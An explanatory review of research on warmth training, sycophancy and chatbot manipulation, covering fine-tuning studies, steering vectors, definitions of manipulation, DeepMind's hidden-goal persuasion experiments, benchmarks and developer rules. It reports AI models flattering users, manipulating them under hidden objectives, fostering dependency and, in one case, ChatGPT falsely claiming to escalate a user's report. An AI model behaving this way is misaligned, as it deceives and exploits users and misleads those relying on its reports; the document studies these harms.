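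The honesty scores are evidence against the claim that warmth is harmless. With uniformly warm training on relevant tasks, honesty fell from 50% to 27% for Llama, from 31% to 22% for Qwen3 and from 68% to 55% for DeepSeek. With matched tone, the scores were 42% for Llama, 51% for Qwen3 and 62% for DeepSeek. Both versions used the same questions, so the difference between them can't be explained by a mismatch between the training topics and the tests.

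That comparison is limited because the experiment had no version with a neutral tone throughout, so it can't show how much honesty the models would have lost without the warm tone. The honesty test also has only 125 items, and its results are hard to predict. In the experiment with general chats, all three models were more honest after warm training than after training on the original replies.

### Instructions without retraining

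Shi and colleagues also tried eight sets of written instructions on Llama and GPT-4o-mini. These results can help settle the dispute because instructions don't change the model itself, so any damage they do cannot come from fine-tuning data.

They used nearly the same warm instructions as Ibrahim and colleagues. Llama's score for avoiding misconceptions fell from 74% to 58%, and its medical reasoning score fell from 43% to 22%. GPT-4o-mini's trivia score fell from 73% to 62%. Ibrahim and colleagues had found similar harm from instructions, though smaller and less consistent than the harm from fine-tuning. At worst, instructing a model to be warm raised its error rate by 14 percentage points when users stated false beliefs.

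However, the same warm instructions raised Llama's maths score from 39% to 65%. Shi and colleagues think the detailed wording may have helped a weak model organise its reasoning. If so, some of the harm may come from the length or wording of the instructions rather than their warmth.

Sycophancy was high under every set of instructions, with GPT-4o-mini siding with the user on at least 89% of questions and Llama on at least 77%. Llama did best when the instructions put accuracy first and allowed warmth only where it didn't compromise the answer. With these instructions, it did better than with the plain ones on ten of the eleven tests, including empathy, trivia, medical knowledge and sycophancy.

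This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants a model that is both warm and honest, but the gain in warmth was modest. Llama's empathy score rose from 3.47 to 3.78, apparently without making it less accurate. Instructions that put emotional connection above everything else raised the score to 4.69, but Llama then avoided only 68% of misconceptions, compared with 80% under the accuracy-first instructions.

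### Does the cold control settle the dispute?

The cold models trained on the same conversations as the warm ones but mostly didn't get worse. For the three models with a cold version, this is good evidence that distribution shift from the conversations themselves wasn't the main cause of the warm models' decline.

However, cold training can also affect accuracy. A short, direct style may help a model answer quiz questions and so offset harm from training on the conversations. The larger Llama scored higher after cold training than before it. Comparing warm models with cold ones may therefore exaggerate how much warmth reduces accuracy. The control for GPT-4o is also weaker than the others because its cold version needed a lower learning rate, which gave it less opportunity to change.

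The two studies also differ in almost everything that might affect the result:

| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| General conversations | 1,617 | 15,870 |
| Passes through them | 2 | 1 |
| Models | Five, from 8 billion parameters up to GPT-4o | Three, all about 8 billion parameters |
| Comparison with warm training | Cold replies, on the three largest models | Original replies, on all three models |
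| Test of sycophancy | User states a false fact | User states an opinion |

The smaller Llama was the only model that both teams used, and Ibrahim and colleagues never trained a cold version of it. It was also the only model that lost general knowledge in their warmth training, which suggests that fine-tuning does more unintended harm to small models. Shi and colleagues trained their models on about five times as many conversations in total, at twice the learning rate used for the openly available models in the *Nature* study. The damage from original replies in their experiment may partly come from this heavier training.

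Both studies test trivia, misconceptions and medical knowledge. After training on general chats, Shi and colleagues' warm models did worse than the original-tone models in four of the nine comparisons, better in four and the same in one. So for small models with heavy training, warmth added little to the damage. But the original-tone version isn't a perfect control either, because its replies hadn't been rewritten, and rewriting can change more than tone.

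The results on sycophancy hardly conflict, because the two tests are very different. Before warm training, Llama already sided with the user on 96% of Shi and colleagues' opinion questions. A model that ignored the user's view would match it about half the time on questions with two possible answers. Llama couldn't get much worse, so we can learn very little from its unchanged score after warm training.

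The teams also disagree about how models respond to emotional users. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to 1,664 questions and found that these made models slightly less sycophantic and more honest, including models trained to be warm. However, accuracy on medical reasoning usually fell, and base Llama sometimes directed the user to crisis support instead of answering. In both studies, the emotion often had nothing to do with the question. A model might respond differently to someone frightened about their own test results than to someone who mentions despair after an arithmetic question about typing speed.

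The most likely explanation is that both teams are partly right. Fine-tuning on unsuitable conversations can damage a small model whatever their tone, and the *Nature* study's average probably includes some of that damage. But the cold versions and the tests with instructions show that warmth can also reduce accuracy by itself. Training large and small models on original, warm and cold versions of the same conversations would separate the two effects.

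Matching tone to task doesn't fully answer the question either, because it avoids the conflict partly by making the model less warm. Only a sixth of the task examples had warm replies. After training on general chats with matched tone, all three models scored lower for empathy than before training. A sad user with a mistaken idea about medication needs warmth and correction in the same reply, which is hard to provide with a rule that assigns one tone to each subject.

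### How to look for a trait inside a model

Researchers can also examine whether warmth and sycophancy are separate inside the model, in the lists of numbers that it uses to represent text. To find a direction for praise, they collect replies with and without praise, average the numbers for each group and subtract:

direction = average with praise − average without praise

They can then check whether this direction identifies praise in new replies. They can also add it to the model's internal activity, as in the trial of relationship-seeking chatbots, and see whether the model praises users more.

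Researchers compare two traits by measuring the cosine of the angle between their directions. A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same. A cosine of 0 means they are at right angles, so pushing the model along one doesn't move it along the other. At a cosine of 0.8, pushing the model one unit along the first direction also moves it 0.8 units along the second.

Persona vectors apply this method to character traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), software can extract a persona vector automatically from a written description of a trait. Developers can use the vector to monitor how strongly the trait is present or to suppress the trait if fine-tuning has introduced it by accident.

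Research on these vectors suggests that agreeableness and sycophancy are closely related. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) cites research in which the agreeableness of a model's persona correlated with its sycophancy at up to 0.87. In its own experiments, ready-made role vectors reduced sycophancy about as well as a vector built for that purpose. But agreeableness usually includes a willingness to go along with others as well as kindness, so it correlates with sycophancy partly by definition. The correlation doesn't show how sycophantic a kind but stubborn persona would be.

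### Agreement and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked for separate directions in a model's activations for three behaviours. If a user says that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model agrees, that is sycophantic agreement. If the user says 6 and the model agrees, that is genuine agreement. If the model tells the user "You are brilliant", that is sycophantic praise, whether or not the user is right. The researchers used only questions the model could answer correctly when nobody suggested an answer, so they wouldn't mistake ignorance for sycophancy.

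In the early layers of the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the two kinds of agreement had almost the same direction, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in later layers. Early layers seem to encode that the model is agreeing, and only later ones whether the user is right. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout.

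The researchers then pushed the model along each direction in turn. Averaged over all layers, the direction for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points and the other two by no more than about 1 point. The separation was less clean elsewhere. In the smaller Llama, the praise direction changed praise by 38.8 points and one of the other behaviours by 7.9. On more realistic questions, such as what lies beneath Denver airport, the agreement direction affected sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much as anything else.

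A developer could therefore remove flattery from a model and leave it just as likely to confirm a user's mistakes. But a developer could also suppress sycophantic agreement without stopping the model from agreeing with users who are right. Vennemeyer and colleagues did not test warmth, emotional validation or mimicry. Of the behaviours they did test, praise is the closest to warmth, but a reply can be warm without praising the user.

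Even sycophantic agreement may not be a single trait. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared giving in on facts with giving in on opinions. In Google's Gemma 3, the internal directions representing the two were similar, with a cosine of 0.84, but in the smaller Llama they were nearly unrelated, with a cosine of −0.11. A detector trained on factual sycophancy in Llama picked out the sycophantic reply from a pair about opinions only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

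This matters for the dispute over warmth training because both teams used Llama. Ibrahim and colleagues tested it for sycophancy about facts, and Shi and colleagues tested it for sycophancy about opinions. If these two kinds of sycophancy are largely separate in Llama, warmth training could worsen one without affecting the other, and both teams' results could be correct.

### Warmth and sycophancy

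Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*. They had language models write 1,000 sets of replies. The replies in each set ranged from very cold to very warm but gave the same answer and agreed with the user to the same degree. They used the coldest and warmest replies to find a direction for warmth in Llama 2, a small model from 2023, and used an existing set of questions to find another for sycophancy.

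The two directions overlapped. Ogasawara and colleagues then steered the model and measured how often it preferred the sycophantic answer in one test and the warm answer in another:

| Steering | Preferred the sycophantic answer | Preferred the warm answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 61.5% |
| More warmth | 84.5% | 66% |
| Less sycophancy | 46% | 26.5% |
| Both, with the original directions | 51.5% | 30% |
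| Both, with the directions separated | 51.5% | 42% to 43% |

Making the model less sycophantic also made it much colder. To separate the two traits, the researchers described the model's activity with one coordinate for each, so they could change either one without changing the other. This recovered part of the lost warmth, but the model was still almost 20 points less warm than before any steering.

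Steering the model to be warmer, by contrast, didn't increase sycophancy. This is weak reassurance, because the model was already sycophantic on 85% of questions and became only slightly warmer.

The overlap may partly come from the examples rather than the model. Very few of the training examples were both warm and free of sycophancy, so it is hard to tell how the model represents that combination. The coldest replies were sometimes contemptuous, so the "warmth" direction partly separates kindness from rudeness. Warm replies also tended to be longer, despite efforts to prevent this. A newer model with better examples might show a clearer separation between warmth and sycophancy.

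### Why separate directions are not enough

Steering changes a model's activity along a chosen direction, whereas fine-tuning adjusts many of the model's internal settings in whatever way makes the training replies more likely. If most friendly replies in the training data also validate the user, the easiest adjustment may strengthen warmth and agreement together, even if the model could in principle represent them separately. The relationship-seeking vector that Kirk and colleagues trained made their model more sycophantic in this way.

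Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of kind replies to people who are right. Those examples don't show how to respond when a sad person is wrong. The model might correct the person kindly, or it might treat agreement as part of being kind, and both behaviors would fit the training data equally well. Finding two directions at right angles shows that kind correction is possible, but doesn't guarantee that training will produce it.

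The training examples therefore need to include warm replies that honestly disagree with the user. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using such examples, like the replies of skilled therapists, or rewarding a model for warmth and accuracy together, but they tried neither. Shi and colleagues trained one small model, in a single run, with a reward mainly for empathy. The reward also included a judgement of each reply's quality and accuracy, but the replies were not checked against correct answers. The model's empathy score rose from 3.59 to 3.92, but its trivia and honesty scores each fell by about 6 points, and it became very slightly more sycophantic.

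Developers can still use directions to check a model after fine-tuning it for warmth. If the fine-tuning also moved the model along its direction for sycophantic agreement, they could notice before release and change the training data. Finding no such shift would be less informative, because the model might have learned to agree in some way that the direction doesn't capture.

### Manipulation is a different skill

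These studies measure whether a model gives wrong answers, sides with users or praises them, but not how well it can get a person to act against their own interests. The honesty test comes closest, but it checks only whether a model will write a false article, not whether readers believe it.

A sycophantic model may be a poor manipulator, because it would tend to agree with a victim's doubts about sending money. Removing sycophancy could therefore make a chatbot a better adviser without making it less useful to a fraudster.

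Warmth training might make a model better at manipulation, make it worse or have no effect. Ibrahim and colleagues warn in their preprint that bad actors could use warm systems to exploit vulnerable people, but their experiments didn't test this. A warm model's extra errors might also give it away, for example if it mixed up details of its cover story. Researchers could measure the effect by giving the warm, cold and original versions of a model the same hidden goal, such as steering volunteers towards the worse of two savings accounts, and counting how many chose the worse account.

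## Can manipulation be told apart from rapport in a conversation?

Researchers must define manipulation before they can count how often a chatbot does it. Philosophers have proposed several definitions and tested them mostly on guilt trips, lies and nagging. Friendly attention is a harder case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) opens with ten tactics that people commonly call manipulation. The first is charming someone into wanting to please you.

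### One message from three senders

Suppose a widower writes that he dreads the evenings and gets the reply, "They must be the worst of it, after so many years of cooking for two. Write to me whenever it gets too quiet." A bereavement counsellor might send this, but so might a companion app whose owner earns more the longer the widower uses it, or a fraudster who plans to ask for his savings next month.

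The popular idea that manipulation bypasses the victim's reason does not separate the counsellor from the fraudster, because the message affects the widower in the same way as long as he believes the same things about its sender. Taken literally, the idea covers only things like hypnosis, or subliminal advertising as people imagine it. The widower can think about the message, so none of the three senders would be manipulating him. A looser version covers any influence other than rational argument, but then all three are manipulating him, and anyone who dresses up for a job interview is manipulating the interviewer. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds that people accept much of what others tell them without deliberating, usually without harm.

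*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) looks instead at the state of mind that the influencer tries to produce. It defines manipulation as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain standards, such as that a belief should be true and an emotion should suit the situation. The fraudster manipulates the widower by trying to make him believe, falsely, that he has found a friend. The counsellor wants the widower to feel less alone, and he has good reason to if she really will answer his messages.

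The app is harder to classify. If its software learned to send such messages because they kept people talking, perhaps nobody tried to make the widower believe anything false. In 2025 Noggle proposed a broader definition of manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, including the mistake of acting against one's own better judgement. The app might meet that definition if its message kept the widower up until two after he had resolved to go to bed. But charm remains a problem, because a person can do a favour for someone charming without making any obvious mistake.

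Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentional, hidden influence on a person's decisions that targets and exploits their vulnerabilities. "Hidden" means that the person isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it. The fraudster fits this definition because he exploits the widower's loneliness and conceals his plan. The counsellor also responds to the widower's loneliness, but she tries to relieve it and is open about her purpose. The app's influence probably isn't hidden if the widower understands that the app picks its messages to keep him talking. If the company mentions this only in terms of service that he has never opened, whether the influence is hidden is debatable.

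One objection to defining manipulation as covert influence is that people often recognise guilt trips and nagging. Susser and colleagues reply that these are usually failed attempts at covert influence. Klenk disagrees, citing an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies. He argues that the agent is manipulating buyers even if they know exactly what the agent is doing. Klenk also worries that the definition shifts responsibility onto victims, who are supposed to end the manipulation by noticing it.

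Klenk's own account is that manipulators want their influence to work but do not care whether it shows the other person good reasons. The fraudster will use sympathy, lies or even honest argument, whichever gets the money. The app's software selects whatever lengthens conversations, so it is manipulative too, even if nobody at the company meant to deceive anyone. The counsellor is not manipulative if she chose her words to help the widower see something true, for example that he has somebody to write to.

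This is the only one of the four accounts that clearly classes the app with the fraudster, but it may be too broad. People often comfort each other without thinking about reasons, and a counsellor who just wanted to soothe the widower might count as a manipulator. Klenk concedes that the account risks classing every generative AI system as manipulative, which would make the label useless.

| Account of manipulation | Counsellor | App paid for time | Fraudster | What one must know beyond the text |
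|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Same as the others | Same as the others | Same as the others | How the message works on the recipient's mind |
| Faulty mental state (Noggle) | No | Unclear | Yes | What the sender is trying to produce, and whether the resulting beliefs and feelings fit the facts |
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | No | Depends on what the user knows | Yes | The sender's purpose, and what the recipient knows or could easily find out |
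| Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | Usually no | Yes | Yes | Why the sender, or the software, chose this message |

Klenk suggests detecting indifference by comparing what a system said with what it would have said if it had aimed to reveal reasons. This test would not flag the app's message to the widower, because a well-meaning counsellor might have written the same words. It might detect indifference in other exchanges, such as when he mentions that his daughter has invited him to stay for a month.

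The philosopher Shlomo Cohen doubts that there is a sharp boundary between manipulation and rapport. In a 2025 book discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he counts much ordinary tact as manipulation, including calming someone's insecurities to keep a conversation smooth. He also argues that manipulation isn't typically bad. If he is right, much rapport-building is mildly manipulative and there is no point in trying to eliminate it. We would still need to separate the harmless cases from the harmful ones, and the sender's purpose would matter as much as before in doing so.

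### What Google DeepMind measured

Google DeepMind's study from March 2026 is the largest attempt to measure manipulation by a chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India, using Gemini 3 Pro. They measured propensity, the share of the model's replies that contained at least one manipulative cue. They also measured efficacy, how often people changed their beliefs or behaviour compared with people who had read one-sided arguments on cards.

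Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented health supplements. Those who talked to the model exchanged at least five messages with it. The model always had a hidden goal of steering them towards one side. Some versions also had instructions to use particular manipulative cues. The others had only the goal, with instructions not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

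In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative cue when the model had instructions to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. The effect on people was much less uneven. These are the shares of participants who switched sides, among those who started out opposed to the model's goal:

| Topic | Read cards | Model with a hidden goal only | Model told to manipulate |
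|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

For policy and finance, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did, with no reliable difference between the two versions. So a model can use more than three times as many manipulative cues without persuading noticeably more people. In the health experiments, the instruction to manipulate did make the model more persuasive. But Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in the policy conversations, so we can't tell from their data whether the cues were responsible.

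The model also affected what people did with money. In the finance experiments, 62% of people whose model was told to manipulate them put part of a bonus payment into their chosen strategy, compared with 60% of those whose model had only the hidden goal and 52% of those who read the cards.

Many participants didn't seem to notice that the model had an agenda. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants whether the model's main priority had been to help them make the best decision for themselves. In the policy and finance experiments, people leaned towards agreeing, with average answers between 3.5 and 3.8 on a five-point scale. The health model scored lower, and people found it more repetitive and less engaging.

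Results from one country were a poor guide to results in another. In 22 of 24 comparisons, people in India differed reliably from those in the UK or the United States in how often they changed their beliefs or acted on them.

### Which cues went with changed minds

Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to search the replies for eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- false urgency or scarcity
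- false promises
- pressure to conform
- blaming or maligning an out-group
- making users doubt their own perception
- making users doubt the people and institutions around them, such as the news media

They then checked which cues correlated with changes in belief or behaviour. When the model appealed to fear or guilt, people were less likely to move towards its position or act on it. When it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on the user's sources of information, people were more likely to change their beliefs. Counting cues therefore predicts influence poorly, because it adds together cues that correlated with opposite results.

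These are correlations, and the model may have used guilt when someone was already refusing to change their mind. The maligning may have been more common on policies where people were easier to persuade. The researchers also tested many combinations of cue and outcome without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the associations could be due to chance.

Flattery, mirroring and rapport-building are not among the eight cues. Akbulut and colleagues chose the list after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics, who considered these cues the most important threats to people's ability to deliberate. But the list came from earlier work by El-Sayed and colleagues, which treated trust and rapport as a foundation for manipulation. A chatbot that spent three weeks befriending the widower and then told him one lie about an investment would score close to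 zero on propensity. The 8.8% therefore doesn't measure how often a model uses friendliness to steer people. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship and romance among the settings future work could assess.

Adding flattery and mirroring to the list would risk flagging honest conversations, which contain them too. Even the existing cues are difficult to recognise. The language model that searched for them was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% on a set weighted towards borderline cases. On a small sample of those cases, experts agreed with lay raters no better than chance, and with the language model only slightly better.

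### Benchmarks and simulated users

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive, so developers often use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test prompts. *DarkBench* (2025) has 660 prompts meant to draw out six kinds of manipulative design, including sycophancy and tactics for keeping users on the service, and other language models judge the replies. It covers more of what responsiveness involves than DeepMind's eight cues do, and it could detect a chatbot begging a user to stay. But each test is a single prompt and reply, so it could not detect that a chatbot had gradually become a user's only company.

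*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 four-turn scenarios. The assistant received an objective hidden from the user, and the judge read the assistant's private reasoning as well as its replies. A form of sycophancy was among the three most common of the 15 strategies studied. Fostering dependency was also fairly common, especially in conversations about emotional support. More capable models tended to score higher for manipulation, but GPT-5.4 was an exception.

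In these tests, GPT-4o both simulated the user and served as the judge. The more manipulative a model was, the less the simulated user resisted it, with a correlation of about −0.89. Emotional blackmail was most strongly linked to reduced resistance, followed by dependency. Among the real people in DeepMind's study, however, appeals to guilt were associated with less influence. The two studies measured different things, so they don't directly contradict each other. But GPT-4o may have simulated the user as people expect a victim of guilt-tripping to behave, and then judged that behavior itself.

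Simulated users also differ from real ones in ordinary tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found simulated customers too wordy, polite and cooperative in customer-service conversations. They volunteered everything the assistant needed and never became truly frustrated. Assistants succeeded in up to 77.8% of tasks with simulated customers, but only 63.6% with real ones.

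*Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users made assistants look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on the hardest ones. This was true even in comparison with American users, whom language models should imitate best. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap between simulated and real behaviour in coding and writing tasks, but combining simulators with different strengths narrowed it.

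DeepMind's study allows a rough comparison of manipulation with human and simulated participants. When Gemini was instructed to manipulate, 30.3% of its replies to people contained manipulative cues, compared with 64.5% of its replies to a language model playing the participant. When it had only a hidden goal, the shares were 8.8% and 22.3%. Akbulut and colleagues think the difference probably comes from how the simulated participants behaved. The simulated participants were told how much they knew and how much to resist, which real people decide for themselves.

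Newer benchmarks still depend on simulation. For *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), released in October, five experts rated how realistic six candidate simulators seemed before the team chose one. This should make the simulated user's writing more realistic, but it can't show that the simulator responds to friendliness as a person would. A simulator also doesn't face the financial loss or loneliness that a real user might.

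### From single messages to whole conversations

Words that look manipulative can be innocent. Klenk gives the example of "you promised to give it to me!", which may be a guilt trip or a fair complaint. Checking single messages therefore wrongly flags honest people who are upset and misses dishonest people who are pleasant.

Suppose one in every 1,000 people who befriend strangers online is a fraudster. If fraudsters and honest people are equally likely to send a particular message, the chance that its sender is a fraudster is still one in 1,000. The invented romance-baiting conversations posed this problem for safety filters because they ended before anyone asked for money.

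A sequence of messages can provide strong evidence of fraud even when no single message does. Suppose fraudsters are ten times as likely as other people to ask about someone's savings, ten times as likely to suggest moving to a private messaging app, and twenty times as likely to recommend an investment. If these clues are independent, all three together multiply the odds of fraud by 2,000. Starting from odds of about 1 to 1,000, that makes fraud about twice as likely as not, while the strongest clue alone would raise the odds only to about 1 to 50.

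These numbers are invented, and real clues are not independent. Somebody who asks about savings is more likely to mention investments, whatever their motives, so multiplying the figures exaggerates the evidence. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) examines a similar problem in research on manipulation, using 202 conversations between five German-speaking users and four chatbot services, with each of the 11,639 exchanges labelled for manipulation. One category is the gradual wearing down of a user's boundaries, which no single exchange would reveal. Neighbouring exchanges resemble each other, so a researcher who treats them as 11,639 separate pieces of evidence will be far too confident. Five users are also too few to represent chatbot users in general.

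*HRGuard* (2026) contains 1,000 five-turn dialogues about manipulation within relationships, which developers can use to test detectors on sequences of messages. The opening turn only sets up the relationship. In half the dialogues, someone then asks an AI assistant for increasingly practical help with manipulating another person, such as planning when to send messages or hiding the plan. In the other half, a person facing repeated pressure asks the assistant to help make sense of it. This shows that an assistant's maker can sometimes learn more from a fraudster's requests than from the friendly messages the victim receives. However, a real courtship lasts much longer than five turns, and its opening weeks may contain nothing to detect.

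Any check of this kind may come too late, because the clearest sign is often the request for money, and by then the victim may trust the fraudster more than the warning. Checking whole conversations also means storing and reading people's most private messages, including those of everyone who is just making a friend.

### Checking the aim

If the counsellor and the fraudster differ in what they want, the most direct check is to find out what each wants. This is rarely possible with people, but someone can at least read a chatbot's instructions, and often its written reasoning.

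Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. For some, the screen labelled manipulative tactics as they appeared, highlighted the wording and explained which hidden incentive it might serve. These people's beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than those of people without this help. They also thought the advice was more biased and the chatbot less ethical and less reliable.

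Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show how such labels would affect conversations with an honest one. If the software flagged a counsellor's kindness as an emotional tactic, the widower might stop listening to her too. In an earlier pilot with 12 people, participants made little use of the warnings when the manipulation was already obvious. One participant said the labels gave a name to "the feeling that it was trying to push me".

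Whether a label ends the manipulation or only weakens it depends on how manipulation is defined. On the hidden-influence account, a chatbot whose tactics are visible no longer succeeds in manipulating anyone. On Klenk's account, it is still manipulative because it still chooses its words for their effect. Smith and colleagues' results give some support to Klenk's worry about leaving the defence to the victim, since the labelled chatbot kept about a fifth of its usual influence.

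An auditor could also check a chatbot's goal before anyone talks to it. DeepMind's simulated conversations included a version of Gemini whose only instruction was to help the participant reach a decision. Manipulative cues appeared in 1.9% of its replies, compared with 22.3% when the same model had a hidden goal and no instruction to manipulate. So an auditor who read the instructions would learn a lot about what to expect, even if the word "manipulate" never appeared in them. This comparison is close to the test Klenk proposed, because it shows how the model talks when it isn't trying to steer the participant. Yue and colleagues likewise found that DeepSeek-V3.2's tactics changed considerably with the objective in its instructions, and they recommend auditing models for implicit goals.

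The companion app would be harder to audit than these experimental chatbots. Its instructions might mention only warmth and support, while its training rewarded whatever kept people talking. An auditor would need to see that reward, and perhaps the targets the company uses to set managers' pay. The auditor could also compare hundreds of the app's conversations with those of a version trained without the reward, especially when the user's interests and the company's diverge, such as at bedtime.

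None of this would expose a fraudster who writes his own messages to the widower and uses a chatbot only to translate them. The chatbot's instructions and training would contain no sign of the fraud, and nothing would reveal his aim until he asked for the money.

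## What do developers and lawmakers restrict?

A rule about chatbots can restrict a trait, such as flattery, a purpose, such as keeping people talking for profit, or the circumstances of a conversation, such as the user's age. Developers have concentrated on traits and purposes, which they can influence through training, while American states have concentrated on circumstances, which are easier to check from outside.

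### Warmth, flattery and emotional reliance

OpenAI used to ask its models to be "warm, empathetic, and helpful" by default, according to its February 2025 post *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. The Model Spec is the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI also asked for a "firm sounding board" rather than a source of praise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode*. Two months later, it released and then withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update, so the written rule wasn't enough to prevent flattery.

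The current version of the Model Spec dates from October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that most of the detailed guidance on style has gone, and that the model should adapt its style to what people prefer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the old and new texts similar overall, but he regrets the loss of passages on kindness and loving humanity, which he doesn't consider matters of style.

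OpenAI has kept a distinction between manner and content. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that users can change a model's tone just by how they write, but can change its truthfulness or objectivity only by an explicit instruction. Under the October text, the model may argue one side if a user asks, but it shouldn't do so on a guess that the user wants to hear it. If the widower writes in short, gloomy sentences and hints that his letters can wait, the model may shorten its own sentences but may not agree about the letters. OpenAI therefore permits accommodation and forbids sycophancy, a distinction similar to the one in Li and colleagues' definition.

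OpenAI admits that models don't reliably follow such rules. Anthropic also tells its Claude models not to flatter people. Yet its report *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, found sycophancy in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Cheng and colleagues also looked at relationships, and found that a model's agreement made people less willing to apologise.

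Another approach is to let users choose. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight in training and to give users more control over how ChatGPT behaves. By the end of 2025, they could turn its warmth, enthusiasm and emoji use up or down. These settings help people who find a gushing chatbot irritating, but they may not protect those most at risk. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the moderately friendly setting produced the most engagement and the most attachment, so many people would presumably choose it.

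In October 2025, OpenAI changed how ChatGPT responds to users who show signs of emotional reliance, which it defines as an unhealthy attachment that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. Search Engine Journal reports that ChatGPT now encourages these users to contact other people and seek professional help. The company's own evaluations found 65% to 80% fewer unsatisfactory replies, but these figures don't show whether users saw their friends more.

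In an earlier post, *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, OpenAI promised more evaluations of emotional effects. TechRadar replied in *OpenAI's high-minded approach to AI-human relationships ignores reality* that OpenAI should ideally have already had a way to detect dependency.

Detection achieves little unless somebody acts on it. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks. Over nearly a month, ChatGPT persuaded Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands. When Adler applied OpenAI's own safety tools to the transcripts, they repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. When Brooks tried to report the problem, ChatGPT falsely told him it was escalating the case within OpenAI.

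These changes would do little to hinder a romance fraudster, who wants warm, fluent messages and can add the lies himself. They apply more directly to tactics for keeping users. A companion encourages the kind of reliance that OpenAI describes when it claims to be lonely as someone says goodbye, or urges a teenager to confide in nobody else. But a company's rules bind only that company, and other companies own the companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested.

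### What developers promise about purpose

OpenAI also says it intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". In its own products, such as ChatGPT, it promises never to use standing instructions to deliberately compromise the model's objectivity.

If OpenAI keeps these promises, ChatGPT shouldn't learn to keep users chatting when they want to go to bed. But outsiders can't easily check this without seeing the rewards used in training. The word "non-beneficial" also leaves OpenAI to decide which time spent with ChatGPT is good for users.

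In a passage Mowshowitz quotes from the October text, OpenAI warns that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" will fail people where they most need its abilities. It also warns against a model that privately decides what someone really wants. This rules out both flattering people and managing them for their own good. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but the choice remains theirs.

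Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, published in January 2026, takes a similar position. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people come back because they benefit, not because they feel compelled. Claude may give someone emotional support while showing that it cares about them having other sources of support. Anthropic suggests that Claude may be manipulating someone if it would be uncomfortable disclosing how it was influencing them, or if they would be upset to find out. This resembles Susser and colleagues' idea of hidden influence.

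Companies that build products on Claude can give it a different name and personality, but they may not turn it against its users' basic interests or have it deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. In Gressel and colleagues' test, models told to pose as human never disclosed that they were AI. Repeating the test on current models would show whether the rule has made any difference. Anthropic concedes that Claude's behaviour may not always match its constitution. Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* objects that language models tend to mirror users' beliefs and spare them the friction another person would provide.

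These promises mostly protect the model's user, but when the user is a fraudster, the victim is someone else. Although both companies prohibit fraud, a request to translate "I missed you today" contains no sign of it.

Google DeepMind focuses on what a model can do. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, a threshold at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. The definition, quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in particular high-stakes contexts. Google DeepMind (2026) still calls the threshold exploratory.

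Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), if a model crosses the threshold, the company must judge that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level before it releases the model outside Google. The company can take competitors into account, because releasing another model probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. This is reasonable for any single release, but it means that one careless company can make it easier for the others to release manipulative models.

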